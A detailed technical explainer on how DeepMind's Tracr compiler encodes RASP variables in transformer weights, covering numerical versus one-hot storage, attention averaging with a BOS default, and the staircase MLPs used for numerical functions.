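# How Tracr encodes numerical variables by activation magnitude

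## RASP, Tracr and the two ways of storing a variable

Tracr is a compiler that turns short, readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of neural network used in today's large language models. Its source language is RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing language, whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) introduced the compiler at Google DeepMind in *Tracr* as a tool for interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers seldom know which algorithm a trained network runs, so they have little to check their explanations against. They know a compiled network's algorithm beforehand, so they can check their explanations against it.

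A compiled network has to carry the program's variables from layer to layer, and Tracr can store them in two formats. One uses a separate dimension for each value the variable can take. The other uses a single dimension and stores the variable's value as the size of one activation (a number the network computes while it runs).

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, such as letters or words, and keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each position. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so earlier layers can store information there for later layers to use.

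Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head scores all the positions in the sequence, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 (the softmax function), and takes a weighted average of what it reads at those positions. If x is the table of residual vectors, with one row per position, then the head computes

```
A      = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ)
output = A x W_OV
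```

The matrix W_QK determines the attention scores, and W_OV determines which part of the residual stream the head copies and where the copy goes. The softmax is the only nonlinear step, so once the attention weights are fixed, a head can average numbers but cannot, for example, square them.

Attention layers alternate with multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the vector by one matrix, replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU function), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The ReLU lets an MLP compute nonlinear functions.

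### RASP

Recurrent neural networks have a well-known parallel in finite state machines, but transformers had none. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav proposed the programming language RASP to supply one in their 2021 paper *Thinking Like Transformers*. A variable in RASP is a sequence operation, or s-op, which holds one value for each position of the input. Two s-ops are built in. For the input "hello", `tokens` gives [h, e, l, l, o] and `indices` gives [0, 1, 2, 3, 4].

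Elementwise functions act at each position separately, as MLP layers do. For "hello", `3 * indices` gives [0, 3, 6, 9, 12].

Moving information between positions takes two operations, `select` and `aggregate`. The first compares two s-ops and produces a selector, a true/false matrix that specifies which positions each position reads from. Lindner and colleagues give this example:

```
select(indices, [1, 0, 2], <)("abc")  =  1 0 0


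0 0 0


1 1 0
```

Each row corresponds to a position that reads, and each column to a position it might read. The first row selects only index 0, the one index smaller than 1. The second row is empty because no index is smaller than 0, and the third selects indices 0 and 1. `aggregate` then averages another s-op over the positions selected in each row. With this selector, aggregating [10, 20, 30] gives [10, 0, 15], where the first value is 10 alone, the second is the default of 0, and the third is the mean of 10 and 20.

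In RASP, `aggregate` can average values or move them between positions, and a program for reversing a string uses it for both. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) goes through the original RASP version on the input "abcde". The program first needs the length of the string. It marks the first position with a 1 and the others with 0, then averages over the whole string to get 0.2, a value that doesn't occur in the s-op being averaged. The reciprocal of 0.2 is the length, 5. Subtracting each position's index and then 1 from the length gives [4, 3, 2, 1, 0], the positions from which the letters must come. A selector that matches these numbers against `indices` has exactly one true entry in each row, so the final `aggregate` returns [e, d, c, b, a] without having to average letters, which have no mean.

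### Six steps from program to weights

Lindner and colleagues divide compilation into six steps. Tracr first traces the program into a graph, with a node for each operation and an edge wherever one operation uses the result of another. The graph starts with `tokens` and `indices` and ends with the program's output.

Next, Tracr computes each s-op's value set, the set of values it can take. This set is finite because the user fixes the model's vocabulary and maximum input length at compile time. The value set of `tokens` is the vocabulary, and that of `indices` runs from 0 to one less than the maximum length. Tracr then works forward through the graph, applying each function of one s-op to every value in that s-op's set, and each function of two s-ops to every pair of values from their sets.

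Going through every pair can produce values that never occur. Suppose an s-op can be 1 or 2, and the program adds it to itself. The sum can only be 2 or 4, but Tracr also pairs 1 with 2, so it lists 2, 3 and 4. Lindner and colleagues accept such extras because they intend their heuristics to give a superset of the true values. An extra value adds an unused dimension to a one-hot variable and does little other harm. A missing value is more serious, and the rule for averages can leave some out.

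In the third step, Tracr translates each node independently. Elementwise functions become MLP blocks, a selector becomes a W_QK matrix, and the `aggregate` that uses it becomes a W_OV matrix. The compiler calculates the weights directly, without training, as described in DeepMind's README for the code.

The fourth step assigns the blocks to layers. A block can run only after everything it depends on, and attention and MLP layers have to alternate, so Tracr places each block according to the longest path leading to it from the input. The allocation is correct, but the compiled model may contain layers that do nothing.

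In its fifth step, Tracr gives each s-op its own set of dimensions in the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others, for the whole depth of the network. A layer can only add to the stream, so if two blocks wrote to the same dimension, a later layer would read the sum of two variables and could not separate them. When a variable has its own dimension, which starts at zero, later layers read the value the block wrote. This makes the residual stream wider, because a variable keeps its dimensions even after the last layer that needs it. Lindner and colleagues count this among the ways compiled models are less efficient than trained ones, which probably reuse dimensions for several features.

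Up to this point, Tracr works in Craft, an intermediate language in which every dimension has a name. In the sixth step, Tracr converts the Craft model into ordinary weight matrices for a decoder-only transformer, the architecture of GPT-style models.

### One-hot vectors and single numbers

Tracr reserves k dimensions for a categorical s-op with k possible values, one per value. It stores the i-th value as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the i-th dimension and 0 in the rest. For a numerical s-op, Tracr reserves a single direction u and stores the number a as the vector a·u. Dimension names show which format is in use. A categorical dimension has a name such as `tokens:a`, with the value after the colon, while a numerical dimension has only the variable's name.

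A count of tokens in a sequence of at most ten is a useful example because both formats can store it. The count runs from 0 to 10, so it has eleven possible values.

| | Categorical | Numerical |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions in the residual stream | 11 | 1 |
| Stored form of 7 | 1 in the eighth dimension, 0 in the other ten | 7 |
| Mean of 3 and 4 | ½ in the dimension for 3, ½ in the dimension for 4 | 3.5 |
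| Distance between 3 and 4 | √2 | 1 |
| Distance between 3 and 10 | √2 | 7 |
| Sum of two such counts | a lookup over 121 pairs, with 21 dimensions for the result | a weighted sum, with 1 dimension for the result |

The numerical format looks better in nearly every respect, and it is better for arithmetic because it preserves order and distance. An attention head that averages numerical values produces the right answer without further computation, while averaging one-hot vectors produces a mixture that doesn't represent any count.

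The numerical encoding is harder to use when a later layer has to treat particular values differently. A linear map can compute any function of a variable stored as a one-hot vector, since it only has to attach the right output to each dimension, but it can compute only straight-line functions of a variable stored as a single number. Any other function requires an MLP that first identifies which value the number represents.

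The same weakness is worse for selectors. In the one-hot format, W_QK is effectively a table with an entry for every combination of query value (from the position that reads) and key value (from the position it might read), so it can represent any true/false condition. If keys and queries are single numbers, the score for a fixed query is a straight line in the key. No straight line is higher at 2 than at both 1 and 3, so such a head could not pick out the positions where a number equals 2. Tracr accepts only categorical keys and queries. The values a head copies can be in either format, but a head can handle categorical values only if it never attends to more than one token.

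### Annotations and defaults

In RASP as Weiss and colleagues defined it, an s-op is a sequence of values, and the language does not specify whether a 1 is a quantity or a label. A compiler needs this distinction to choose dimensions and weights, so Lindner and colleagues extended the language to annotate each s-op as categorical or numerical.

The right format for a variable depends on how the program uses it, as well as on the values it can take. The count in the table could be stored either way. In the paper's sorting program, the number of smaller tokens gives each token its target position, and a selector then compares this number with `indices`, so it has to be categorical. A program that averaged the same number would need it to be numerical.

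S-ops without an annotation are categorical. Lindner and colleagues state this default without arguing for it, but there are good reasons for it. The one-hot format works for every finite set of values, including letters and true/false values, and selectors require it. A numerical default would fail on the first s-op in most programs.

Tracr always treats `tokens` and `indices` as categorical, and it rejects a program that annotates either of them as numerical. Tokens are often letters, which have no numerical value. Indices are numbers, but programs mainly use them in selectors, which compare positions. Treating both as categorical also simplifies the model's input layer, which only has to look up a one-hot vector for each token and another for each position. To use a token's value as a quantity, a programmer can apply an elementwise function that returns its input unchanged and annotate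 the result as numerical.

### Magnitude with a sign

Lindner and colleagues describe a numerical variable as "the magnitude of a dedicated one-dimensional subspace". In Tracr, this magnitude is a coordinate along one fixed direction, so it can be negative, unlike a magnitude in the usual mathematical sense, which is a length.

In the source file `bases.py`, DeepMind (2022) defines a basis direction as having a name but no magnitude, and a vector as a list of these directions and a list of `magnitudes`. The code subtracts these magnitudes from one another and multiplies them by −1. The 0s and 1s of a one-hot vector are also magnitudes in this sense.

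Some programs depend on a variable's sign. One example in `lib.py` (DeepMind, 2022), `pair_balance`, subtracts the fraction of closing brackets so far from the fraction of opening brackets. For the input "a()b(c))" the result is [0, 1/2, 0, 0, 1/5, 1/6, 0, −1/8]. The final value is negative because the string has one more closing bracket than opening brackets. A larger program checks for balanced brackets by testing whether this variable ever falls below zero, so a format that kept only absolute size could not distinguish one surplus closing bracket from one surplus opening bracket.

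A numerical dimension holds 0 both when no layer has written to it and when a layer has stored the number 0 in it. The two cases differ in the categorical format, where an unwritten variable is a row of zeros and a stored value always includes a 1.

### The beginning-of-sequence token

The selector for "abc" above had an empty row, and RASP gives the default value 0 there. An attention head cannot do this unaided, because its softmax weights always sum to 1, even when no position is selected. If all the scores are equal, the head attends to every position equally, so in the example it would return 20, the mean of 10, 20 and 30, instead of 0.

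Tracr solves the problem by requiring every input to a compiled model to start with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which the head attends to when the selector picks nothing. Lindner and colleagues give selected positions a score of 1, unselected positions 0 and the BOS token ½, then multiply all the scores by 100. If the selector picks one position, that position scores 100 and the BOS token scores 50, so the BOS token gets a share of only about e⁻⁵⁰, or 2 × 10⁻²², of the attention. If the selector picks nothing, the BOS token scores 50 and the other positions score 0, so the BOS token gets almost all the attention and the head writes the default.

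Tracr builds the score of ½ from two dimensions of the stream. `one` holds 1 at every position, and `tokens:bos` holds 1 only at the BOS token. An entry of ½ in W_QK links the two, which gives the BOS token a score of ½ from every reading position. The RASP program never refers to the BOS token, so a programmer can write selectors with empty rows and the compiler will handle them. Some trained transformers also seem to use their first token as a default target for attention, though Lindner and colleagues chose the design for practical reasons.

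### No layer normalisation

Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer. The usual method, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of the coordinates from the vector at each position and divides by their standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale and offset to each dimension. Tracr's transformer leaves out layer normalisation. Lindner and colleagues mention this only briefly, but numerical variables could hardly work otherwise, because Tracr encodes their values by activation magnitude, which normalisation would change.

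A four-dimensional stream might hold a categorical variable with two values in its first two dimensions and one number in each of the last two. If the vector is (1, 0, 0, 5), normalisation turns the 5 into 1.70. If the vector is (1, 0, 0, 10), normalisation turns the 10 into 1.72. The difference between five and ten almost disappears because the larger number also increases the standard deviation it is divided by.

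Other variables also affect the normalised value. In the vector (1, 0, 5, 5) the last coordinate is again 5, but after normalisation it is 0.99. A later layer that received 0.99 at one position and 1.70 at another could not identify them as the same number. The trained scale and offset do not correct this, because they are the same at every position, while the mean and standard deviation vary between positions.

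Layer normalisation does less damage to a one-hot vector. Before the trained scale and offset are applied, it shifts all the coordinates by the same amount and divides them by the same positive number, so the largest coordinate among a variable's dimensions remains the largest. The variable's value can still be recovered, but Tracr's weights would need changing to do so because they are designed for exact 0s and 1s. Users can transfer compiled weights to other decoder-only transformers, but only to versions without layer normalisation.

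## Writing a number and averaging it with attention

Lindner and colleagues use a short program called `frac_prevs` as their main example of a compiled model. At each position, it computes the fraction of tokens so far, including the current one, that are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line produces 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere. The second makes each position read from itself and every earlier position, and the third averages `is_x` over those positions. The mean of 0s and 1s is the fraction that are 1, so the input "xacx" gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

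The listing omits the annotations in `lib.py`, where DeepMind marks both `is_x` and the result as numerical and sets the default value to 0. The program needs the `<=` selector because attention in Tracr runs in both directions unless the user asks for a causal model, in which no position can attend to a later one. In a causal model, an always-true selector would give the same result.

### Fourteen dimensions

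The compiled model accepts up to five tokens from the vocabulary a, b, c, x. Lindner and colleagues label all 14 dimensions of its residual stream:

| Dimensions | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens:a`, `tokens:b`, `tokens:c`, `tokens:x`, `tokens:bos`, `tokens:pad` | 6 | the token, as a one-hot vector |
| `indices:0` to `indices:4` | 5 | the position, as a one-hot vector |
| `one` | 1 | 1 at every position |
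| `is_x` | 1 | a number |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | a number |

The input layer fills the first 12 dimensions, and the program's own variables need only the last two. With up to five tokens, `frac_prevs` can take 11 values (0, 1 and the nine fractions between them with denominators up to 5), so it would need 11 dimensions as a categorical variable.

The model has four layers, two of which do nothing. Layers come in pairs, with attention before the MLP, but the only attention head needs `is_x`, which an MLP layer must compute first. The first attention layer is therefore idle, the first MLP layer writes `is_x`, the second attention layer writes `frac_prevs`, and the last MLP layer only completes the second pair.

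The table below follows the input through the model. Tracr numbers positions from the first real token, so the BOS token has no index.

| | bos | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token dimension holding 1 | `tokens:bos` | `tokens:x` | `tokens:a` | `tokens:c` | `tokens:x` |
| Index dimension holding 1 | none | `indices:0` | `indices:1` | `indices:2` | `indices:3` |
| `one` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
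| `is_x` after the first MLP layer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` after the second attention layer | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The output layer then reads the numbers from the `frac_prevs` dimension without rounding them or looking them up in a list of permitted values.

### From a one-hot token to a number

In Tracr's source code, the function `map_categorical_to_numerical_mlp` builds the layer that computes `is_x`. The layer has a single hidden unit:

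```
hidden = ReLU(0·tokens:a + 0·tokens:b + 0·tokens:c + 1·tokens:x)
is_x   = 1·hidden

W₁ = (0, 0, 0, 1)ᵀ        W₂ = (1)
```

The first matrix, W₁, is a lookup table that holds the function's value for each letter. At an "x", only `tokens:x` is 1, so the multiplication picks out the last entry, which is 1. At any other letter it picks out a 0. The ReLU leaves these values unchanged, and W₂ copies them into the `is_x` dimension. The BOS token has no entry in the table, so `is_x` stays at 0 there. When Tracr places this small layer in the 14-dimensional stream, it fills the rest of both matrices with zeros.

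The same design works for other functions. A unit test in the repository uses a variable with the values 0 to 5 and the function 1/(x + 1), for which W₁ is the column 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6. For an input of 3, the layer outputs 1/4. The layer needs only one hidden unit, however many values the variable can take, and its output is exact apart from rounding. However, the ReLU comes after W₁, so the layer turns any negative entry into 0, and some programs compile incorrectly.

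The layer is not strictly necessary for `frac_prevs`. Lindner and colleagues point out that `is_x` contains essentially the same information as `tokens:x`, which already holds 1 at each "x" and 0 elsewhere. Someone choosing the weights by hand could have the attention head average `tokens:x` directly. Tracr adds the layer because it translates each operation in the program separately.

### The attention scores

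The head needs scores that are high for selected positions and low for the others, with the BOS token in between. Lindner and colleagues build them from two matrices:

```
W_QK  = T⁻¹ (W̃_QK + W_BOS)
W_BOS = ½ x_one x_tokens:bosᵀ
```

W̃_QK is the selector's table of 1s and 0s. W_BOS has one nonzero entry, ½, which links `one` to `tokens:bos` (x_one and x_tokens:bos are unit vectors along those dimensions). T⁻¹ is the inverse temperature, 100 by default, which sets how sharply the softmax separates high scores from low ones. Transformers usually divide attention scores by the square root of the key size, but W_QK as defined here already includes that factor.

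For `frac_prevs`, the part of W_QK that isn't zero looks like this, with queries in the rows and keys in the columns:

| | `indices:0` | `indices:1` | `indices:2` | `indices:3` | `indices:4` | `tokens:bos` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `indices:0` | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `indices:1` | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `indices:2` | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `indices:3` | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
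| `indices:4` | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| `one` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The letter "a" is at index 1, so its vector has a 1 in both `indices:1` and `one`. Its scores are the sum of those two rows, which is 100 for the first "x" and for "a" itself, 0 for the two later letters, and 50 for the BOS token.

Any BOS score strictly between 0 and 100 would rank the tokens correctly. A score of 50 is equally far from the scores of selected and unselected positions, which makes the smaller of the two gaps as large as possible.

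### From scores to weights

The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Since e¹⁰⁰ is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, more than a 32-bit number can hold, implementations first subtract the largest score from all of them, which leaves the weights unchanged. Selected positions then contribute 1 each to the total, the BOS token contributes e⁻⁵⁰, and unselected positions contribute e⁻¹⁰⁰ each. For the letter "a" this gives:

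| | bos | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight | 1.0 × 10⁻²² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| `is_x` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The head multiplies each weight by `is_x` and adds the results. Its W_OV matrix only has to copy the total from the `is_x` dimension to the `frac_prevs` dimension, with a coefficient of 1.

More generally, suppose the selector picks k of the n tokens, and that m of the selected tokens and u of the unselected ones are "x". The head's output is

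```
             m + u·e⁻¹⁰⁰
    ────────────────────────────
    k + e⁻⁵⁰ + (n − k)·e⁻¹⁰⁰
```

which is very close to m/k. The largest error comes from the attention that leaks to the BOS token. For "a", where k is 2 and m is 1, the output is about 5 × 10⁻²³ below 1/2. The repository's integration tests use 32-bit arithmetic, in which neighbouring numbers around 1/2 are at least 3 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so this error disappears in rounding. Longer inputs make little difference, because even a million unselected positions would add only about 4 × 10⁻³⁸ to the denominator.

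The formula also shows why the inverse temperature has to be large. With lower values in place of 100, the same input would give:

| Inverse temperature | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.409 | 0.344 | 0.434 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.498 | 0.333 | 0.499 |
| 100 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At an inverse temperature of 1, the first position outputs about half the correct value, because it gives almost two-thirds of its attention to the BOS token and to tokens that the selector excludes. The errors fall below 1 per cent at an inverse temperature of 10 and are too small to measure at 100.

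### Why the head computes a mean

Because softmax weights sum to 1, k positions with the same high score get a weight of 1/k each, and the head returns the average of their values. Raising the scores doesn't change the weights, since it raises them all equally.

To return a sum, a head would have to multiply this mean by k. W_OV can multiply by a constant, but k varies by position. In the example, k is 1 at the first letter and 4 at the last.

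The mean therefore doesn't determine how many tokens matched. For "xacx", the output is 1/2 at "a", where one of two tokens has matched, and also at the final "x", where two of four have. In DeepMind's example in `lib.py`, the program looks for "l" in "hello" and returns 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5. The value falls at the last letter even though the number of "l"s stays at two. Counting instead needs attention that always includes the BOS token, followed by an MLP layer.

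An equal-weighted mean also requires the selected positions to have exactly equal scores. Lindner and colleagues encounter this requirement when they consider combining two selectors with `or`. The simplest approach is to add the two matrices, which gives a score of 1 where one selector is true and 2 where both are, or 100 and 200 after multiplication by 100. If any position satisfies both selectors, a position that satisfies only one gets at most e⁻¹⁰⁰ times as much attention, so the head effectively leaves it out of the mean.

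### Averaging one-hot vectors

A mean suits numerical variables but not categorical ones. If `is_x` were categorical, it would have one dimension for false and one for true, and the head would average each of them separately:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean in the dimension for false | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Mean in the dimension for true | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The second row contains the right fractions, but the rest of a compiled model cannot use them in this form because only the first position holds a valid one-hot vector. Tracr's output layer would choose the dimension with the largest entry, so at "c" it would output "false" instead of 1/3. At "a" and the final "x", the two entries are equal.

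Later layers would also compute wrong results from the mixture. Suppose a head averages one-hot vectors for the numbers 1 and 3. The result has 1/2 in each of their two dimensions and nothing in the dimension for 2, although 2 is the mean. If the next layer uses a lookup table to square the variable, it averages the table's entries for 1 and 3 and outputs (1 + 9)/2 = 5 instead of 4, the square of the mean.

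The program for reversing a string avoids this problem because its selector picks one position per row, and the mean of one vector is that vector.

### When the selector picks nothing

The selector in `frac_prevs` always includes the current position, so it never has an empty row. Replacing `<=` with `<` would make the program compute the fraction of "x" among strictly earlier tokens, and the first token's row would be empty. For the input "axc", the `<` version gives 0, 0, 1/2.

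The two zeros have different causes. At the first position, the head falls back on the BOS token, which has 0 in `is_x`, and writes 0. At the second position, the head attends to the first letter, which isn't an "x", so 0 is the true fraction.

The stored numbers differ very slightly because the softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero. The "x" in the middle contributes about 2 × 10⁻²² to the first output and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to the second. These differences are far too small to affect a later layer, so the fact that the first position had no tokens to average can't be detected from `frac_prevs` there. The attention weights do show it, and a separate count of the selected positions would too.

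Empty selections are common in RASP programs. For example, the `shift_by` program in DeepMind's `lib.py` moves a sequence along by a fixed number of positions, so the first few positions select nothing. In an online discussion, vlad m, one of Tracr's developers, said that default values "come up pretty often". By contrast, the developers didn't seem to need combinations of selectors and left them out of the first release.

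The attention head could return a default other than 0. The default is set by the entry of W_OV that maps `tokens:bos` to the output. The repository's tests cover several defaults, including 2 and −3, and the head returns them correctly. However, the compiler rejects any default except 0 for a numerical `aggregate`.

A default of 0 has the practical advantage that the head writes nothing at the BOS position. With a default of 2, the head would also write 2 there, because the BOS token attends to itself. If a later head averaged that variable and had an empty selector, it would read this 2 from the BOS token and add it to its own default.

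### Averaging other numbers

Nothing in this arithmetic requires the averaged values to be 0 or 1. The attention weights depend only on the selector, and W_OV copies any number in the same way. One unit test in the repository checks this with a selector that is always true. It builds the head directly, without compiling a RASP program, and runs it both with and without causal attention:

| Input values | Output when every position reads all the values | Output with causal attention |
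|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 at every position | 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 0 at every position | −1, −0.5, 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

The test allows an error of only about 10⁻⁷. The causal column contains running means, some of them negative, and `frac_prevs` performs the same calculation on 0s and 1s. However, Tracr compiles a numerical `aggregate` only over 0s and 1s, because the step that infers value sets imposes that restriction.

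## Computing a function of a number with a discretising MLP

An attention head can write an average into a numerical dimension, but most programs then have to compute a function of that average, such as its reciprocal or whether it is negative. These functions are nonlinear, so Tracr computes them with the ReLU units of an MLP.

The first layer of the MLP sorts the input into buckets, and the second layer gives each bucket its output. Tracr uses the value set to determine which inputs can occur, and places the buckets around those values. Lindner and colleagues describe this block in a few sentences and give no formulas, so the formulas below are reconstructed from their description and from the unit tests in DeepMind's repository.

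### Building a staircase

Let the known input values, in increasing order, be v₁, v₂, …, vₘ. Tracr puts a threshold midway between each pair of neighbours. The output starts at f(v₁) and changes by f(vₖ₊₁) − f(vₖ) when the input passes the threshold between vₖ and vₖ₊₁:

```
tₖ     = (vₖ + vₖ₊₁) / 2
output = f(v₁) + Σₖ stepₖ(x) · (f(vₖ₊₁) − f(vₖ))
```

Here stepₖ(x) is 1 if x has passed the threshold tₖ and 0 otherwise. If x has passed only the first threshold, the output is f(v₁) + f(v₂) − f(v₁), which is f(v₂). Each further threshold that x passes replaces the previous value with the next one, so the output is always the value of f at the known input nearest to x.

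A single ReLU unit cannot produce a step, because its output keeps rising after it leaves zero. Two units with the same slope can, since their difference levels off:

```
aₖ       = ReLU(L(x − tₖ) + 1)
bₖ       = ReLU(L(x − tₖ))
stepₖ(x) = aₖ − bₖ
```

| Input | aₖ | bₖ | aₖ − bₖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ tₖ − 1/L | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tₖ − 1/L < x < tₖ | L(x − tₖ) + 1 | 0 | between 0 and 1 |
| x ≥ tₖ | L(x − tₖ) + 1 | L(x − tₖ) | 1 |

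The step is therefore a ramp of width 1/L that ends at the threshold. L is the compiler's exactness parameter (`mlp_exactness` in the code). Its default is 100, so the ramp is 0.01 wide.

The two matrices of an MLP, W₁ and W₂, hold the coefficients in these formulas. W₁ multiplies x by L for every hidden unit and adds the offsets 1 − Ltₖ and −Ltₖ. Layers in Craft have no separate bias terms, so the offsets come from the `one` dimension. W₂ multiplies aₖ by the change in f and bₖ by the negative of that change. The starting value f(v₁) needs one more hidden unit, which copies `one` and so always holds 1.

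Unlike the layer that turns a one-hot variable into a number, this layer can output negative numbers, because all the function's values are in W₂, which is applied after the ReLU. One unit test checks that cubing −2 gives −8.

DeepMind's README attributes this method to universal approximation theory. Hornik (1991) proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily well if it has enough hidden units. *Appendix B — Universal Approximation Theorem* illustrates this result for functions of one variable, using binary units that output 1 if the input reaches a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. In Tracr, a pair of ReLU units closely approximates one binary unit.

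Tracr's task is easier than the problem the theorem addresses, because Tracr only has to compute f correctly at a finite list of inputs. A finite number of units can give the exact values at those inputs. The function doesn't need to be continuous either, so it can be a test such as `x < 0`.

### Squaring a number

One of the unit tests squares a variable whose possible values are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Six values have five thresholds between them, so the layer needs ten hidden units for the steps, plus the one for the starting value. With L at 100 and an input of 2, the units hold these numbers:

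| Threshold | Change in x² | aₖ | bₖ | Step | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | | | 4 |
| −1.5 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 351 | 350 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 251 | 250 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 151 | 150 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 51 | 50 | 1 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The sum starts at 4 (the square of −2), falls to 0, and rises back to 4 (the square of 2). The test also runs the layer at −2, then repeats both inputs for the identity and cube functions.

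An input of 1.4 is not in the list. It lies between the thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5, so the layer treats it as 1 and outputs 1, although the square of 1.4 is 1.96. The output falls between two listed results only on a ramp. At 1.495, halfway up the ramp that ends at 1.5, the layer outputs 2.5. The staircase is flat beyond the ends of the list, so an input of 10 gives 9 and an input of −7 gives 4.

Sometimes f is undefined for one of the listed values. Another test covers this case by computing 1/x with 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the list. It requires a logged warning and the correct results for 1, 2 and 3. The simplest layer that passes this test leaves 0 out of the list, so the bucket around 1 extends downwards without limit and the layer would return 1 for an input of 0.

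The layer also runs at the BOS position, where a numerical variable normally holds 0 and `one` holds 1, so it writes f(0) there if 0 is in the list. This is harmless for squaring, because f(0) is 0. But if f returns 1 when an average is 0, the layer writes 1 at BOS. A later head that averages this result with an empty selector then reads that 1 instead of giving RASP's default of 0.

### Is it a piecewise linear approximation?

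Lindner and colleagues write in the main text that MLPs with numerical inputs and outputs "use piecewise linear approximations". This is literally true, because a ReLU layer computes only functions made of straight pieces. In the staircase, the pieces are wide, flat treads and steep ramps.

However, most readers would take the phrase to mean that the layer joins the known points with straight lines. For the squaring example, such a layer would output 2.2 at 1.4, much closer to the true 1.96 than the staircase's 1. It would need five hidden units for its slopes instead of ten for the steps, and no large number L. It would also be exact at the listed values. The paper's appendix uses the word "discretises", which describes the layer better.

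A staircase removes small errors in the input. If rounding turns a 2 into 2.00001, the staircase still outputs 4, while a layer that joined the known points with straight lines would output 4.00005. The staircase also suits functions whose results are labels. A test such as `x < 0` should return true or false, but straight lines would give a mixture of the two for many inputs between the known points.

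Linear interpolation would work better than a step function when an input is missing from the list of values. Suppose a program copies a number that can be 0.6, but the nearest listed values are 1/2 and 2/3. The step function changes it to 2/3, while interpolation would leave it at 0.6. The step function's flat sections also have zero slope, which blocks methods that rely on gradients.

### How far apart the values must be

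The staircase is exact at a listed value only if that value is not on a ramp. If two neighbouring values vₖ and vₖ₊₁ are separated by a gap g, the threshold between them is g/2 above vₖ and g/2 below vₖ₊₁.

The upper value is always safe because the ramp ends at the threshold. The lower value has to be at or below the start of the ramp:

```
vₖ ≤ tₖ − 1/L
vₖ ≤ vₖ + g/2 − 1/L
g/2 ≥ 1/L
```

Neighbouring values must therefore be at least 2/L apart, which is 0.02 when L is 100. Whole numbers easily meet this condition, but fractions may not. The fractions from which Tracr calculates counts get closer together as the counts grow.

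If the gap is too small, the output for the lower value wrongly includes part of the step. The error is the change in f multiplied by 1 − Lg/2. Neighbours with the same output need no minimum gap, because the step between them has height zero.

The condition also means that L must be at least 2 for whole-number inputs. The compiler's documentation describes values between 1 and 100 as reasonable, but at L = 1 the ramps are as wide as the gaps between whole numbers. In the squaring example, an input of 2 would then be halfway up the ramp that ends at 2.5, and the layer would output 6.5 instead of 4.

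Errors in the input also reduce this margin. A value can fall by g/2 before it reaches the ramp below, but rise by only g/2 − 1/L before it reaches the ramp above. For whole numbers and the default L, these margins are 0.5 and 0.49. Errors in averages computed by attention are many orders of magnitude smaller than either margin.

### Why L cannot be arbitrarily large

In exact arithmetic, increasing L makes the ramps steeper and the layer more accurate, but on a computer it also causes rounding errors, because each step is a small difference between two large numbers. The compiler's documentation warns of numerical issues from "large parameter norms".

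Near 100, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 8 × 10⁻⁶ apart, so a step calculated from two hidden units of that size can differ from 1 by about as much. W₂ then multiplies this error by the change in f. The squaring example avoids the error at L = 100 because all of its hidden units hold whole numbers small enough to be stored exactly.

Beyond 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, 32-bit floating-point numbers cannot represent every whole number, so the offsets 1 − Ltₖ and −Ltₖ can round to the same value. For the squaring layer, this happens at every threshold if L is 10⁸. The two units in each pair then have identical weights and offsets, so every step disappears and the layer outputs its starting value of 4 for every input.

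L has a wide range of usable values between the two limits. If the listed values lie between −1 and 1 and are at least 0.01 apart, L must be at least 200, and the hidden units then stay below about 400. This is more than the documented maximum of 100, but far below the sizes at which 32-bit arithmetic fails.

Lower precision narrows the range. DeepMind's integration tests force 32-bit precision on TPUs, Google's AI chips, because those chips otherwise use a 16-bit format for matrix multiplication. The standard 16-bit format can represent every whole number exactly only up to 2,048. With L at 100, a hidden unit reaches that value when the input is about 20 above the threshold.

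The tests allow for rounding. An integration test compiles a whole program and accepts a numerical output if it differs from the correct value by no more than 0.5 per cent of that value plus 10⁻⁷. For a correct value of 4, anything from 3.98 to 4.02 passes. For a correct value of 0, the output must be within 10⁻⁷. The unit tests of the MLP run in 64-bit arithmetic and allow errors of only about 10⁻⁷.

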